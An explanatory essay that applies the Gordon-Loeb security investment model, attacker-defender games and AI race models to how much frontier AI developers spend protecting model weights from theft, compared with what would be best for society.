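The firm in Gordon and Loeb's original model counts only its own losses, and real firms seem to do the same. In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a report to the US Department of Homeland Security by Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), executives described how they decide on security spending. They gave little, if any, consideration to externalities when making those decisions.

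The same project produced an extension of the model by Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou. Society's best spending satisfies the same first-order condition as the firm's, except that L now includes the external loss as well as the private loss. In their example, the firm has a vulnerability of 64 percent, a private loss of $400,000 and an α of 0.00001 per dollar. It should spend $60,000 for its own sake. If a breach would cost other people another $400,000, the best amount for society is $126,274. The firm therefore spends 52 percent less than it should. (Their text misprints the $60,000 as $66,274 in this sum.)

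They also prove that the best level of spending for society is at most 37 percent of the total expected loss, private and external combined. In their abstract, they instead claim that external loss raises the best level of spending by no more than 37 percent of the expected external loss, but their own breach function shows that this is wrong.

Suppose the firm's private loss is $156,250. αvL is then exactly 1, the point above which security becomes worth buying, so the firm should spend nothing. Including an external loss of $10,000 adds $6,400 to the expected loss and raises the best spending from zero to about $3,150. This increase exceeds 37 percent of the added expected loss, which is $2,354, because the firm was already at the point where any further loss would justify spending. The 37 percent limit still holds for total spending, since 37 percent of the whole expected loss is about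 $39,000.

Because the limit applies to private and external losses combined, the best level of spending for society may exceed the firm's entire expected loss. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, report that this becomes possible once the external loss is about 172 percent of the private loss. A firm acting only for its own benefit would not spend that much, even if it fully understood the risks.

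### Spending on model weights

In the invented example of a weight theft, the developer loses $500 million and everyone else loses $12 billion. Suppose somebody is certain to try to steal the weights within the year, so that L is the loss from a theft. With its existing security, the developer has a 50 percent chance of losing the weights, and α is 0.1 per million dollars. The first $10 million of extra spending would halve the probability of a theft to 25 percent. Halving it again would take another $20 million, and halving it a third time would take another $40 million.

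The vulnerability and α are as invented as the rest of the example, since nobody has published data linking a developer's spending to its chance of losing the weights. With these numbers, and with all amounts in millions of dollars, the developer's best spending is:

(√(0.1 × 0.5 × 500) − 1) / 0.1 = (5 − 1) / 0.1 = $40 million

The total loss is $12,500 million, so the best amount for society is:

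(√(0.1 × 0.5 × 12,500) − 1) / 0.1 = (25 − 1) / 0.1 = $240 million

The developer spends $200 million a year less on security than would be best for society, which raises the chance of a theft from 2 percent to 10 percent. The table shows who bears the expected costs at each level of spending.

| Extra spending | Chance of theft | Developer's spending plus its expected loss | Others' expected loss | Total |
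|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $250 million | $6,000 million | $6,250 million |
| $40 million | 10% | $90 million | $1,200 million | $1,290 million |
| $240 million | 2% | $250 million | $240 million | $490 million |

Raising the security budget from $40 million to $240 million would save society a net $800 million. The developer would lose a net $160 million, because it would spend $200 million more on security and reduce its own expected loss by only $40 million. Spending $240 million would leave the developer no better off than if it had added no security. A board that considered only the company's finances would be right to reject the larger budget.

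The $40 million that the developer spends out of self-interest still reduces the total expected cost from $6,250 million to $1,290 million, which is 86 percent of the reduction that the best possible spending would achieve. Someone who thinks developers already have enough reason to protect their weights could accept every number in the example and point out that self-interest removes most of the danger. Spending more would still be worthwhile for society, because at $40 million the next dollar reduces the total expected loss by $25.

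### Why spending rises more slowly than the loss

The total loss in the example is 25 times the developer's private loss, but the best spending for society is only six times what the developer chooses, because each additional dollar of security reduces the probability of theft by less than the one before. With this breach function, doubling αz + 1 halves the probability of theft but cuts the effect of the next dollar to a quarter, so the loss must be four times as large to make that dollar worthwhile. A loss 25 times as large therefore raises αz + 1 only fivefold, from 5 to 25, which means spending, z, rises sixfold.

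The best spending therefore grows roughly with the square root of the loss once spending is large. At low levels it grows faster, because the formula subtracts 1 before dividing by α, so doubling the loss more than doubled the best spending in the example by Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou.

The square root makes the answer less sensitive to bad guesses about a catastrophe. If the external loss were $102 billion instead of $12 billion, more than eight times as large, the best spending for society would only about triple, from $240 million to $706 million. The cost of getting the spending wrong grows much faster, as the last column of the next table shows. That column gives how much the total expected cost would fall if the developer spent what is best for society instead of what is best for itself. Each row changes only the assumption listed, and the percentages in brackets are the chances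 of a theft.

| Assumption | Developer's choice | Best for society | Cost of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $40 million (10%) | $240 million (2.0%) | $800 million |
| α of 0.01 instead of 0.1 | $58 million (32%) | $691 million (6.3%) | $2,530 million |
| α of 1 instead of 0.1 | $15 million (3.2%) | $78 million (0.6%) | $253 million |
| External loss of $2 billion | $40 million (10%) | $102 million (4.5%) | $76 million |
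| External loss of $52 billion | $40 million (10%) | $502 million (1.0%) | $4,275 million |
| External loss of $102 billion | $40 million (10%) | $706 million (0.7%) | $8,868 million |
| Private loss of $2 billion | $90 million (5.0%) | $255 million (1.9%) | $271 million |
| Private loss of $15 billion | $264 million (1.8%) | $357 million (1.4%) | $32 million |
| Every dollar removes the same percentage of remaining risk | $57 million (5.0%) | $137 million (0.2%) | $516 million |

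As α rises, each dollar of security buys more protection, but the developer also needs fewer dollars. Its spending peaks at $62.5 million, a quarter of its expected loss, when α is 0.016. If α were as low as 0.004, it would spend nothing. The spending gap shrinks as α rises, but only with the square root of α, so each dollar of security would have to become four times as effective to halve the gap.

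The developer's own loss matters at least as much. If a theft took 1 percent off a $1.5 trillion valuation, the developer would lose $15 billion and would spend $264 million on security in its own interest, more than the social optimum in the original example. The social optimum would then rise to $357 million, but the extra $93 million would bring a net benefit of only $32 million, which is small compared with the uncertainty in every other number. A developer whose valuation would fall this much after a theft therefore hardly needs a law to make it protect its weights.

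Investors might not react this way. Gordon and colleagues studied four firms that had suffered major breaches (Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase) and concluded that such breaches often hurt a firm's earnings for the year but usually have no significant effect on its stock in the long run. Three of these firms lost customers' data rather than the product they sold. A frontier developer that lost its best model might fare worse, so the cases are evidence against the $15 billion figure but don't rule it out.

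The last row of the table uses a function from Gordon and Loeb's second family, with α chosen so that $40 million still reduces the chance of a theft from 50 to 10 percent. The gap nevertheless falls from $200 million to $80 million, because each additional dollar now removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, and the developer reaches a very low probability of theft for much less money. Knowing exactly what the developer's current security achieves is therefore not enough to determine the gap, which also depends on what security would achieve at levels of spending that the developer has never tried.

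### Time, risk and attackers who react

Gordon and Loeb treat the decision as a single choice in a single period, but some security spending buys things that last. A guarded building completed this year will still protect the weights next year, although software and training go out of date. Krutilla and colleagues extend the model so that the firm builds up a stock of security equipment and skills, part of which wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The yearly cost of the stock is this lost value plus the return the firm could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

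If these two costs total less than 100 percent of the stock's value each year, security is cheaper than the original model implies, and the firm should have more of it. For plausible rates, Krutilla and colleagues found that the best stock is about two to six times as large as in the one-period model, though the yearly cost may be higher or lower.

Suppose the two costs in the weights example total 25 percent of the stock's value each year, and α describes the effect of the stock. The developer would then want a $90 million stock, which would cost $22.5 million a year and leave a 5 percent yearly chance of theft. Society would want a $490 million stock, which would cost $122.5 million a year and leave a 1 percent chance. Both get better protection for less money per year, but the developer still has less than a fifth of the stock that society would want.

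Attacks also tend to come in clusters, for instance after hackers discover a weakness in widely used software. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models this by having each attack raise the chance of another soon afterwards. In its simulations, a firm that increases its spending after an attack does significantly better than one that follows a fixed plan. Increasing spending after an attack may help an AI developer less, because it has to notice the attack before it can react, and even a strong response may come too late if the weights have already been stolen.

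The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model is risk neutral, so it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million. That is reasonable for a developer with $60 billion in revenue and a private loss of $0.5 billion, but less reasonable for the external loss, which includes a small chance of a catastrophe. Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend the model for catastrophic losses or for protecting national assets.

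People usually pay extra to avoid a small chance of a disaster, so assuming risk neutrality probably understates society's best spending. If society would pay as much to avoid the $1 trillion catastrophe as a risk-neutral society would pay to avoid a $2 trillion one, the best spending rises from $240 million to about $325 million. This change is smaller than many in the table, again because of the square root.

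Gordon and Loeb also assume that a firm can make an attack less likely to succeed but can't affect whether anyone attacks. The weights example assumes that an attack is certain. If there were only an even chance of one, the developer would spend $25 million, and the best amount for society would be $167 million. In practice, better security could also lead a thief to give up, choose an easier target, or spend more on the attack. The developer gets more protection for its money than the breach function implies if he gives up, and less if he tries harder.

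The smooth breach function is another simplification. A developer may have to pay for an entire isolated network or new chip design before it gets any of the benefit. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that fixed costs can push a firm's total spending above 37 percent of its expected loss, and that if the costs are high enough the firm should spend nothing.

The most serious practical difficulty is that a developer doesn't know its breach function. Gordon and colleagues found in their survey that all firms have trouble even estimating their future losses from breaches. Companies that suffer many small breaches can learn from them how often their defenses fail, but a developer with no known thefts has very little evidence to learn from.

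This uncertainty can widen the gap between the developer's best spending and society's. Suppose α in the weights example is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1, and no one can find out which before choosing a budget. The developer's best spending then falls from $40 million to about $24 million, while society's rises from $240 million to about $463 million. If security turns out to be very effective, a small budget is enough for both. If it is weak, the developer gains little from a large budget because each dollar does little to protect its own $500 million, but a large budget is still worthwhile for society, which has 25 times as much at stake.

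## What changes when the attacker is a state?

In the weights example, the first $10 million of extra security halves the chance of a theft. That is plausible for a criminal who tries a few well-known tricks and then moves on, but a government can keep trying for years by many routes and only has to succeed once. Brundage notes that the Stuxnet attack, which the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. It worked even though Iran took the plant's security very seriously. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) describes how Chinese hackers stole plans for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into some of its less secure suppliers and using that access to reach the others.

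Suppose a developer's systems have ten weaknesses, each of which gives a skilled attacker a 50 percent chance of reaching the weights. An attacker who tries all ten will succeed 99.9 percent of the time. Repairing five lowers this only to 97 percent, and repairing nine lowers it to 50 percent. The tenth repair removes about as much risk as the other nine together. Against an amateur who knows about only one of the weaknesses, repairing that one may be enough.

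### When the first dollar buys too little

Gordon and Loeb's second breach function describes a target that is hard to protect because it is so exposed to begin with:

S = v^(αz + 1)

If α is 0.1 per million dollars, every $10 million spent multiplies the chance of theft by v. When v is 50 percent, the first $10 million halves the chance to 25 percent, as in the earlier example. When v is 98 percent, it lowers the chance only to 96 percent.

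The slope of this function is α × ln(v) × S, where ln is the natural logarithm and ln(v) is negative. A dollar spent when z is zero therefore reduces the expected loss by:

First dollar's benefit = −α × v × L × ln(v)

If this is a dollar or less, the firm should spend nothing, because every later dollar does even less. Otherwise, solving the first-order condition gives:

Best z = ln(first dollar's benefit) / (−α × ln(v))

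Suppose a state is certain to try to steal the weights, v is 98 percent, and the developer would lose $500 million. The first dollar spent on security would reduce the developer's expected loss by 0.1 × 0.98 × 500 × 0.0202, or 99 cents, so its best choice is to add no security, even though it expects to lose $490 million. Society would lose $12.5 billion, so the first dollar would reduce its expected loss by nearly $25, and the best amount to spend is about $1.6 billion. Spending that much would reduce the chance of a theft to 4 percent and the total expected cost, including the security, from $12.25 billion to about $2.1 billion.

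The developer's choice to spend nothing depends closely on the size of its loss. It would start spending if its loss were above $505 million, only 1 percent more than the example assumes. With a loss of $2 billion, it would spend $681 million and cut the chance of a theft to 25 percent. If the theft reduced a $1.5 trillion valuation by 1 percent, the developer would spend about $1.7 billion out of self-interest, slightly more than the best amount for society in the original example.

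The result also depends heavily on v. The next table keeps the losses and α the same, and the percentages in brackets are the chance of theft that remains after the spending.

| Vulnerability without extra spending | Developer's choice | Best for society |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $41 million (2.9%) | $88 million (0.1%) |
| 90% | $148 million (19%) | $453 million (0.8%) |
| 95% | $174 million (39%) | $801 million (1.6%) |
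| 98% | Nothing (98%) | $1,588 million (4.0%) |
| 99% | Nothing (99%) | $2,508 million (8.0%) |
| 99.9% | Nothing (99.9%) | $2,225 million (80%) |
| 99.95% | Nothing (99.95%) | Nothing (99.95%) |

As vulnerability rises from 95 to 98 percent, the developer's budget falls from the largest in the table to zero. Nobody could measure a developer's vulnerability to a foreign intelligence agency precisely enough to tell these cases apart. In the last row, spending nothing is best even for society. Gordon and Loeb conclude more generally that a firm may do best to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information, because very safe information needs little extra protection and very exposed information costs too much to protect.

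### Security that works only when it is complete

In that function, the first dollar still reduces the chance of a breach more than any later one. The ten weaknesses are different because the first repairs achieve almost nothing. A breach function is S-shaped if spending does little at first, then a great deal, and then little again. The economist Kjell Hausken analyzed S-shaped functions in 2006 and found that the best level of spending can exceed 37 percent of the expected loss, according to *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023).

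Hausken also found that, with his S-shaped function, a firm should spend nothing on security while its vulnerability is low. Once vulnerability reaches a threshold, the firm should spend a substantial amount, and the amount then rises smoothly as vulnerability increases. If each dollar adds at least as much protection as the one before, the firm should spend either nothing or the maximum.

To find its best budget, a firm facing such a curve has to compare funding the whole program with funding none of it. It can't decide one dollar at a time, because extra spending may not be worthwhile for the first $500 million but may be worthwhile for much of the next $500 million.

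An extreme case is a program that does nothing until it is finished. Suppose $1 billion would pay for an isolated network, new hardware and stricter staff vetting, and would cut the chance of a state stealing the weights from 90 to 10 percent. The expected savings, before the cost of the program, are:

Developer: (0.9 − 0.1) × $0.5 billion = $0.4 billion

Society: (0.9 − 0.1) × $12.5 billion = $10 billion

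The developer would lose $0.6 billion by buying the program, while society would gain $9 billion. If the price fell below $0.4 billion, the developer would buy the whole program on its own. At any price between $0.4 billion and $10 billion, it would buy none of it, even though society would gain from the purchase. The underinvestment is therefore either zero or the full price of the program.

At a price of $1 billion, the developer buys the program once its own loss from a theft passes $1.25 billion, so even a small increase in that loss can close the gap completely if it crosses this threshold. The threshold is less than 0.1 percent of a $1.5 trillion valuation, so a developer whose investors cared at all about the theft might well buy the program. But a state that keeps the weights to itself takes no customers from the developer, and Ladish believes that most state attacks go undetected,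 so investors may never hear of the theft.

The same developer can have very good reasons to defend itself against criminals, since the $40 million budget from the earlier example would still more than pay for itself. A company might then have excellent security by ordinary business standards and no serious protection against a state, without misjudging its own interests. Ladish, who runs Palisade Research and previously worked on security at Anthropic, expected roughly this outcome in early 2024. He thought commercial incentives might take companies to SL3, and some perhaps to SL4, but not to SL5.

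### When the attacker reacts to the defense

So far this section has treated the state's effort as fixed, but even the best hackers have to choose their targets. Ladish explains that a previously unknown software flaw can cost millions of dollars to find, and each use risks revealing it to the software's maker, who then fixes it. He thinks advanced states can break into almost anything, but not into everything at once. A company ranked 400th on a government's list of targets therefore needs less protection than one at the top, where he expects the leading AI companies to be.

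Ebel and Mitra model a defender who acts first and an attacker who sees the result. Each attempt has the same chance of success, s, and costs the attacker the same amount, c. A success is worth G. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in y attempts is:

1 − (1 − s)^y

The attacker chooses the number of attempts that maximizes its expected profit. Once s falls below about c/G, even one attempt costs more than its expected gain, so the attacker gives up. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that achieves this the "Price of Deterrence".

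Suppose the weights are worth $10 billion to a state and each attempt to steal them costs it $50 million. Under the simple security function from the weights example, each attempt succeeds half the time if the developer spends nothing more on security. The state would make about seven attempts and have a 99 percent chance of stealing the weights. If the developer spends $40 million, each attempt has only a 10 percent chance of success, but the state would make about 29 attempts and still have a 95 percent chance of stealing the weights.

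To deter the state completely, the developer would have to reduce each attempt's chance of success to about 0.5 percent, which costs about $990 million. Up to that point, each dollar spent on security saves the developer only about 50 cents, so the developer spends nothing. The same dollar saves society about $12.50, so society would be better off if the developer spent the full amount. The gap between what the developer spends and what would be best for society grows from $200 million in the original example to $990 million.

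Now suppose the weights are worth only $2 billion to the state. It stops attacking once each attempt has about a 2.5 percent chance of success, and reducing the chance to that level costs the developer about $190 million. The developer pays this in its own interest, because it avoids an expected loss about 2.5 times as large. It spends nearly five times what it would against an attacker who makes a single attempt. Further spending would not benefit society, because there is no attack left to prevent. An attacker who reacts to the defense can therefore close the gap between what the developer spends and what is best for society if deterrence is cheap enough for the developer, or widen it if deterrence is worth the cost only to society.

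Deterrence requires the attacker to know how good the defense is. Lillethun and Sharma (2024), in *Strategic Cyberwarfare*, assume instead that both sides choose their spending at the same time, because governments keep their capabilities secret. In their model, whichever side spends more on a system wins it, as in an auction where the losers also pay their bids. The side with less at stake often spends nothing, since it would probably lose anyway.

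The table applies their model to a state that values the weights at $10 billion. It assumes that there is only one route to the weights and that a dollar spent on attack matches a dollar spent on defense. Both sides vary their spending unpredictably, so the figures are averages. The cost to society excludes the attacker's spending.

| Total harm from a theft | Harm the defender takes into account | Defense spending | Chance of theft | Cost to society |
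|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.5 billion | Its own $0.5 billion | $12.5 million | 97.5% | $12.2 billion |
| $12.5 billion | All of it | $5 billion | 40% | $10 billion |
| $2.5 billion | Its own $0.5 billion | $12.5 million | 97.5% | $2.45 billion |
| $2.5 billion | All of it | $312.5 million | 87.5% | $2.5 billion |

When a theft would do $12.5 billion of harm, society is better off if the defender takes all of that harm into account. When the harm is only $2.5 billion, society is slightly worse off if the defender does so, because the state has more to gain than society has to lose and responds to a stronger defense by spending more on the attack. The defender spends an extra $300 million to prevent only $250 million of expected harm. Lillethun and Sharma find the same two outcomes for networks of private companies. Companies left to defend themselves spend too little if they have more at stake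 than the attacker, but a central authority can spend too much if the attacker has more at stake.

The number of ways in also matters, because the defender has to guard all of them while the attacker needs only one. Lillethun and Sharma therefore divide the defender's stake by that number. With two ways in, society's $12.5 billion stake counts as $6.25 billion, less than the state's $10 billion. Closing off a route may then be worth more than outspending the attacker on every route.

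Timing also matters in Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams's model in *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, though the model mainly concerns attackers with many possible targets. A company that chooses its defense before the attackers decide what to do counts the attacks it will deter as a benefit. If both sides choose at once, the company takes the number of attacks as given and has less reason to spend. A state that spends months studying a developer's systems probably learns enough about the defense that a strong one could deter it. But the developer has to guess what the weights are worth to the state, and if it guesses too low, it may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a defense that fails to deter the state.

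Heavy enough attacks can also make a company stop investing in security. In *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment* (Hausken, 2006), a firm invests most when the average level of attack is a quarter of the return it requires on security spending. Once the average level reaches that return, the firm invests only if formal rules require it to.

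### Is defense against states hopeless or too expensive?

Brundage uses the term "security doomer" for someone who thinks that developers can't protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In the model, the first belief means vulnerability is so close to 100 percent that even society should spend nothing. The second means the one-step program would cost more than the $10 billion it would save society.

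There are reasons for both beliefs. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. If the developer in the example spent $54 billion of its $60 billion revenue each year, that would be $18 billion, and the program would cost society more than it saved. But he made this guess when AI companies' budgets were much smaller, and the cost of guards and isolated networks doesn't necessarily rise with a company's sales. Brundage accepts that some security measures would be too disruptive. A company could not tolerate a measure that slowed its research by half or drove its researchers to a competitor, and requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many non-citizens whose work is essential.

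His answer is to stop protecting most algorithmic ideas and concentrate on the weights of the most capable models. One asset with a few well-understood exits is easier to guard than a whole company, so v may be lower for the weights alone. According to the earlier table, lowering v from 98 to 90 percent would raise the developer's spending from nothing to $148 million.

Brundage also points to things that people have protected successfully. Nuclear states guard their weapons against theft while keeping them ready for use. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, routinely protect secret cryptographic keys that could be worth billions to a thief, even though much of the world's online trade depends on those keys. These cases suggest that valuable things can be secured while in constant use, but model weights are harder to protect in some respects. A missing warhead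 is noticeable, unlike a copied file, and a secret key fits on one small device, whereas a popular model has to run on thousands of chips. RAND's design for an SL5 data center is more relevant evidence, but nobody has yet tested such a building against a state.

Brundage wants theft to cost much more than building an equivalent model, so that a rational state would build its own. The option to build also limits the prize, G, in Ebel and Mitra's model. If a state could build the same model for $1 billion, it would have little reason to value a stolen copy at $10 billion. With G at $1 billion and attempts at $50 million each, the developer could deter the state for about $90 million and would gladly do so. The argument is weaker if the state lacks the chips or expertise to build the model at any reasonable price, or would pay heavily to have it a year sooner.

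Brundage expects protection to become cheaper. Single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many services, made companies more secure and saved their staff time. He hopes for similar gains from confidential computing and from shared, well-tested designs for the software through which researchers use a model, with governments and companies splitting the cost. He says nobody will know how far costs can fall until developers try.

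In the model, cheaper protection means a higher α or a lower price for the one-step program. If α doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 in the 98 percent case, the developer's spending would rise from nothing to $169 million, and the chance of a theft would fall to about 49 percent. The gap between its spending and the best amount for society would halve, to about $800 million. Cutting the price of the one-step program from $1 billion to $500 million would save society a great deal if someone else paid for it, but the developer still wouldn't buy it.

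## Does competition push security spending down?

The developer in the examples so far sets its security budget as if it had no rivals, and it underspends only because other people bear most of the harm from a theft. Competition could make it spend even less. Heavy security can delay a model's release, and customers may not wait. This could create a collective action problem, in which each developer does better by skipping security measures, though all would do better if all adopted them.

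### A game for two developers

Two equally successful developers, A and B, each have to decide whether to secure their weights. Security costs a developer 1 and saves it 3 in losses from theft. If only one developer secures its weights, it also loses 3 in market position to the other, because its models come out later.

| | B secures its weights | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A secures its weights** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
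| **A doesn't** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B secures its weights, A gets 2 if it does too and 3 if it doesn't. If B doesn't, A gets −1 if it secures its weights and 0 if it doesn't. Either way, A does better without security, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 0 although they could have had 2 each by securing their weights.

The table includes only the two developers. Even if a theft harmed no one else, both would gain from a binding rule that made them secure their weights.

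Only the order of the payoffs matters here. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same point about a similar table for the race to build artificial general intelligence. The same order can arise in the weights example, where $40 million of security reduces the developer's expected loss by $200 million, a net gain of $160 million. Suppose the measures also delay a release, and 2 percent of customers switch to the rival for half a year. The developer loses $300 million in profit, which the rival gains. If both developers buy the security, neither loses customers and each gains $160 million. A developer that buys it alone loses $140 million overall, while its rival gains $300 million. Measures that cost only $40 million might not delay a release, but an isolated network or much tighter limits on access could.

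Competition can reduce the developer's spending from $40 million to nothing. Even without rivals, the developer wouldn't spend the $240 million that is best for society, because it doesn't bear the harm to outsiders. Both developers would welcome a rule that required $40 million, but not one that required $240 million, which would eliminate their gain. Developers may therefore sincerely ask for regulation and still oppose rules as strict as society would want.

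### What would remove the problem

In the game, a developer secures its weights if its own net benefit from security is greater than the market position it would lose by acting alone. The dilemma arises when that benefit is positive but smaller than the loss.

| Change to the game | Net benefit of security | Market position lost by acting alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | Neither secures its weights |
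| Security causes less delay | 2 | 1 | Both do |
| Security saves the developer 5 instead of 3 | 4 | 3 | Both do |
| Security is free | 3 | 3 | Neither has a reason to choose one way or the other |
| A developer without security pays a fine of 2 | 4 | 3 | Both do |
| Security saves the developer only 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | Neither does, and neither wants a rule |

Even free security wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer would still lose market position from the delay that security measures cause. Better security tools help more if they also save researchers' time, as Brundage hopes they will.

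Developers also compete repeatedly. Suppose each secures its weights as long as the other has always done so, and stops for good if the other ever fails to. A developer that drops its security gains 3 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 2 in every round. Dropping security is therefore the better choice only if the chance of another round is below one in three. But this arrangement requires each developer to see whether the other is securing its weights, and companies keep many of their defenses secret. A developer that expects the next model to win the whole market may also expect no further rounds, and so no future gains to lose by dropping its security.

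*Against racing to AGI* argues that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. A developer that drops security to save a month gains nothing if its rival does the same in response.

The developers could try to agree to slow down releases until everyone has better security, but competition law may discourage them, because this could look a lot like an agreement to restrict supply. An article in Lawfare argues that even the perception that American antitrust authorities might act can deter cautious companies from cooperating on safety.

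In most industries, competition doesn't seem to make products unsafe. Airlines compete on price, for example, but not by skipping engine checks. *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, a talk by the philosopher Amanda Askell, attributes this to customers, liability law and regulation, which usually give companies enough reason to make safe products. Competition can push safety below the best level for society when these incentives are too weak, such as when customers can't judge a product's safety. Model weights are an extreme case because most of the potential victims aren't customers.

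Askell, Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue at greater length in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead AI companies to invest less in making their systems safe, secure and socially beneficial than they otherwise would. They call this a collective action problem, provided that companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society, as they believe many would. A company that doesn't care about outsiders may still want a rule that protects its own profits, but not one that goes further.

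OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) lists the paper's four strategies: communicating risks and benefits, collaborating on technical work, increasing transparency, and creating incentives to follow standards. In the game, transparency helps developers see whether others are doing their part, and shared technical work could reduce the cost and delay of security.

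### Models of a race

A race for one very large prize could push security spending down much more than ordinary competition for customers does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

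A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. A team that reduces s slightly raises its chance of winning by 1/μ times the reduction, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. It also makes a disaster more likely if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The team is at its best level of precaution when the two effects are equal:

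s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this exceeds 1, the team takes every precaution. More teams and greater enmity both reduce precautions. Precautions increase with μ, because a team gains less from cutting corners when ability matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of a disaster when μ is 2.

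| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

(Their printed formula for teams that know only their own ability contains a slip that would give five teams with an enmity of 1 a negative chance of disaster. The table uses the correct integral.)

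Information makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table. When everyone's ability is public, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes very few precautions. A frontier developer in that position would be under the most pressure to postpone security work that slows it down.

The model is about accidents and needs some changes to fit theft. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model hurts all the companies equally, because everyone gets 0. In the weights example, the developer bears only 4 percent of the loss, so it has less reason to be careful than a team in the race. Only the winner's precautions matter in the race, whereas a thief could also steal the second-best AI model. The winner of the race also takes the whole prize, but today several frontier developers sell their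 AI models side by side, and a developer that is delayed by a month loses some customers rather than everything.

Other race models reach different conclusions about how the number of competitors affects risk. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), rivals choose how far to push an unsafe activity that will destroy them all if it passes some unknown limit. The most reckless competitor determines which levels of risk can persist, and all the competitors end up choosing the same level. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Merging a few AI companies would therefore not necessarily make the remaining companies more careful.

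In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), companies keep racing no matter how large the possible catastrophe is, because the loss would fall on all of them. A company that expects its rival to cause the catastrophe anyway can't escape the loss by holding back, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision. This reasoning applies less to theft, because a developer that secures its weights at least avoids its own losses from a break-in.

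### When rivals have equally capable models

A thief who already has one frontier model gains little from stealing another that can do the same things. How much one developer's security benefits the public therefore depends on how well its rivals protect their own weights.

Suppose two developers have equally capable models. The first theft of either model does $12 billion of harm to outsiders, and a second theft adds no further harm. One developer's security then protects outsiders only if the other's model is not stolen. Suppose also that the two thefts are independent and that each developer still loses $500 million if its own model is stolen. The table uses the breach function from the weights example.

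| Chance that the rival loses its weights | Average external loss that a theft from this developer adds | This developer's best spending for society |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $11.8 billion | $238 million |
| 10% | $10.8 billion | $228 million |
| 50% | $6 billion | $170 million |
| 90% | $1.2 billion | $82 million |

If a developer has five rivals, each with a 50% chance of losing an equivalent model, the best spending falls to $56 million, only slightly more than the $40 million the developer would spend in its own interest. If all six improved their security together, the best amount would be about $228 million each. A developer that declines to spend far more than its rivals may therefore be right that the extra money would do little good, even though the industry spends far too little.

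The sums change if a thief can choose between targets. Suppose he needs only one copy, can see both developers' defenses, and makes a single attempt against the weaker one. The less secure developer's best option is to spend $40 million and accept an expected loss of $50 million, for a total cost of $90 million. Each developer would therefore pay up to $90 million to be the more secure of the two. As they tried to stay ahead of each other, each would spend between $40 million and $90 million.

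Fear of being the weakest target pushes spending up, but not far enough. Society would want both developers to spend about $167 million, because the thief goes wherever security is worse. The developers would have less reason to outspend each other if the thief used his copy to take customers from both, or if he attacked both, as a state with enough hackers may do.

Chinese labs reportedly turned to OpenAI when Anthropic made distillation harder, which is some evidence that copiers switch targets. But distilling a model through ordinary accounts is much easier than stealing its weights, so an attacker who has spent years getting inside one company may be less willing to switch.

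Interdependence can also make the two-developer game easier to solve. Suppose that securing its weights alone saves a developer only 1 instead of 3, because a thief's copy of its rival's model takes its customers anyway, and that the delay loses it only 1 in market position. If both developers secure their weights, they still get 2 each. If only one does, it gets −1 and its rival gets 1. If neither does, they both get 0. Each developer now wants to secure its weights if the other does, but not otherwise, so neither needs a fine if it has good reason to believe that the other will act.

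### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic say

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes the security of model weights as "a collective-action problem" because one developer's measures have much less value to society if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them. This argument applies when other developers have equally capable models, even if security isn't bad for business.

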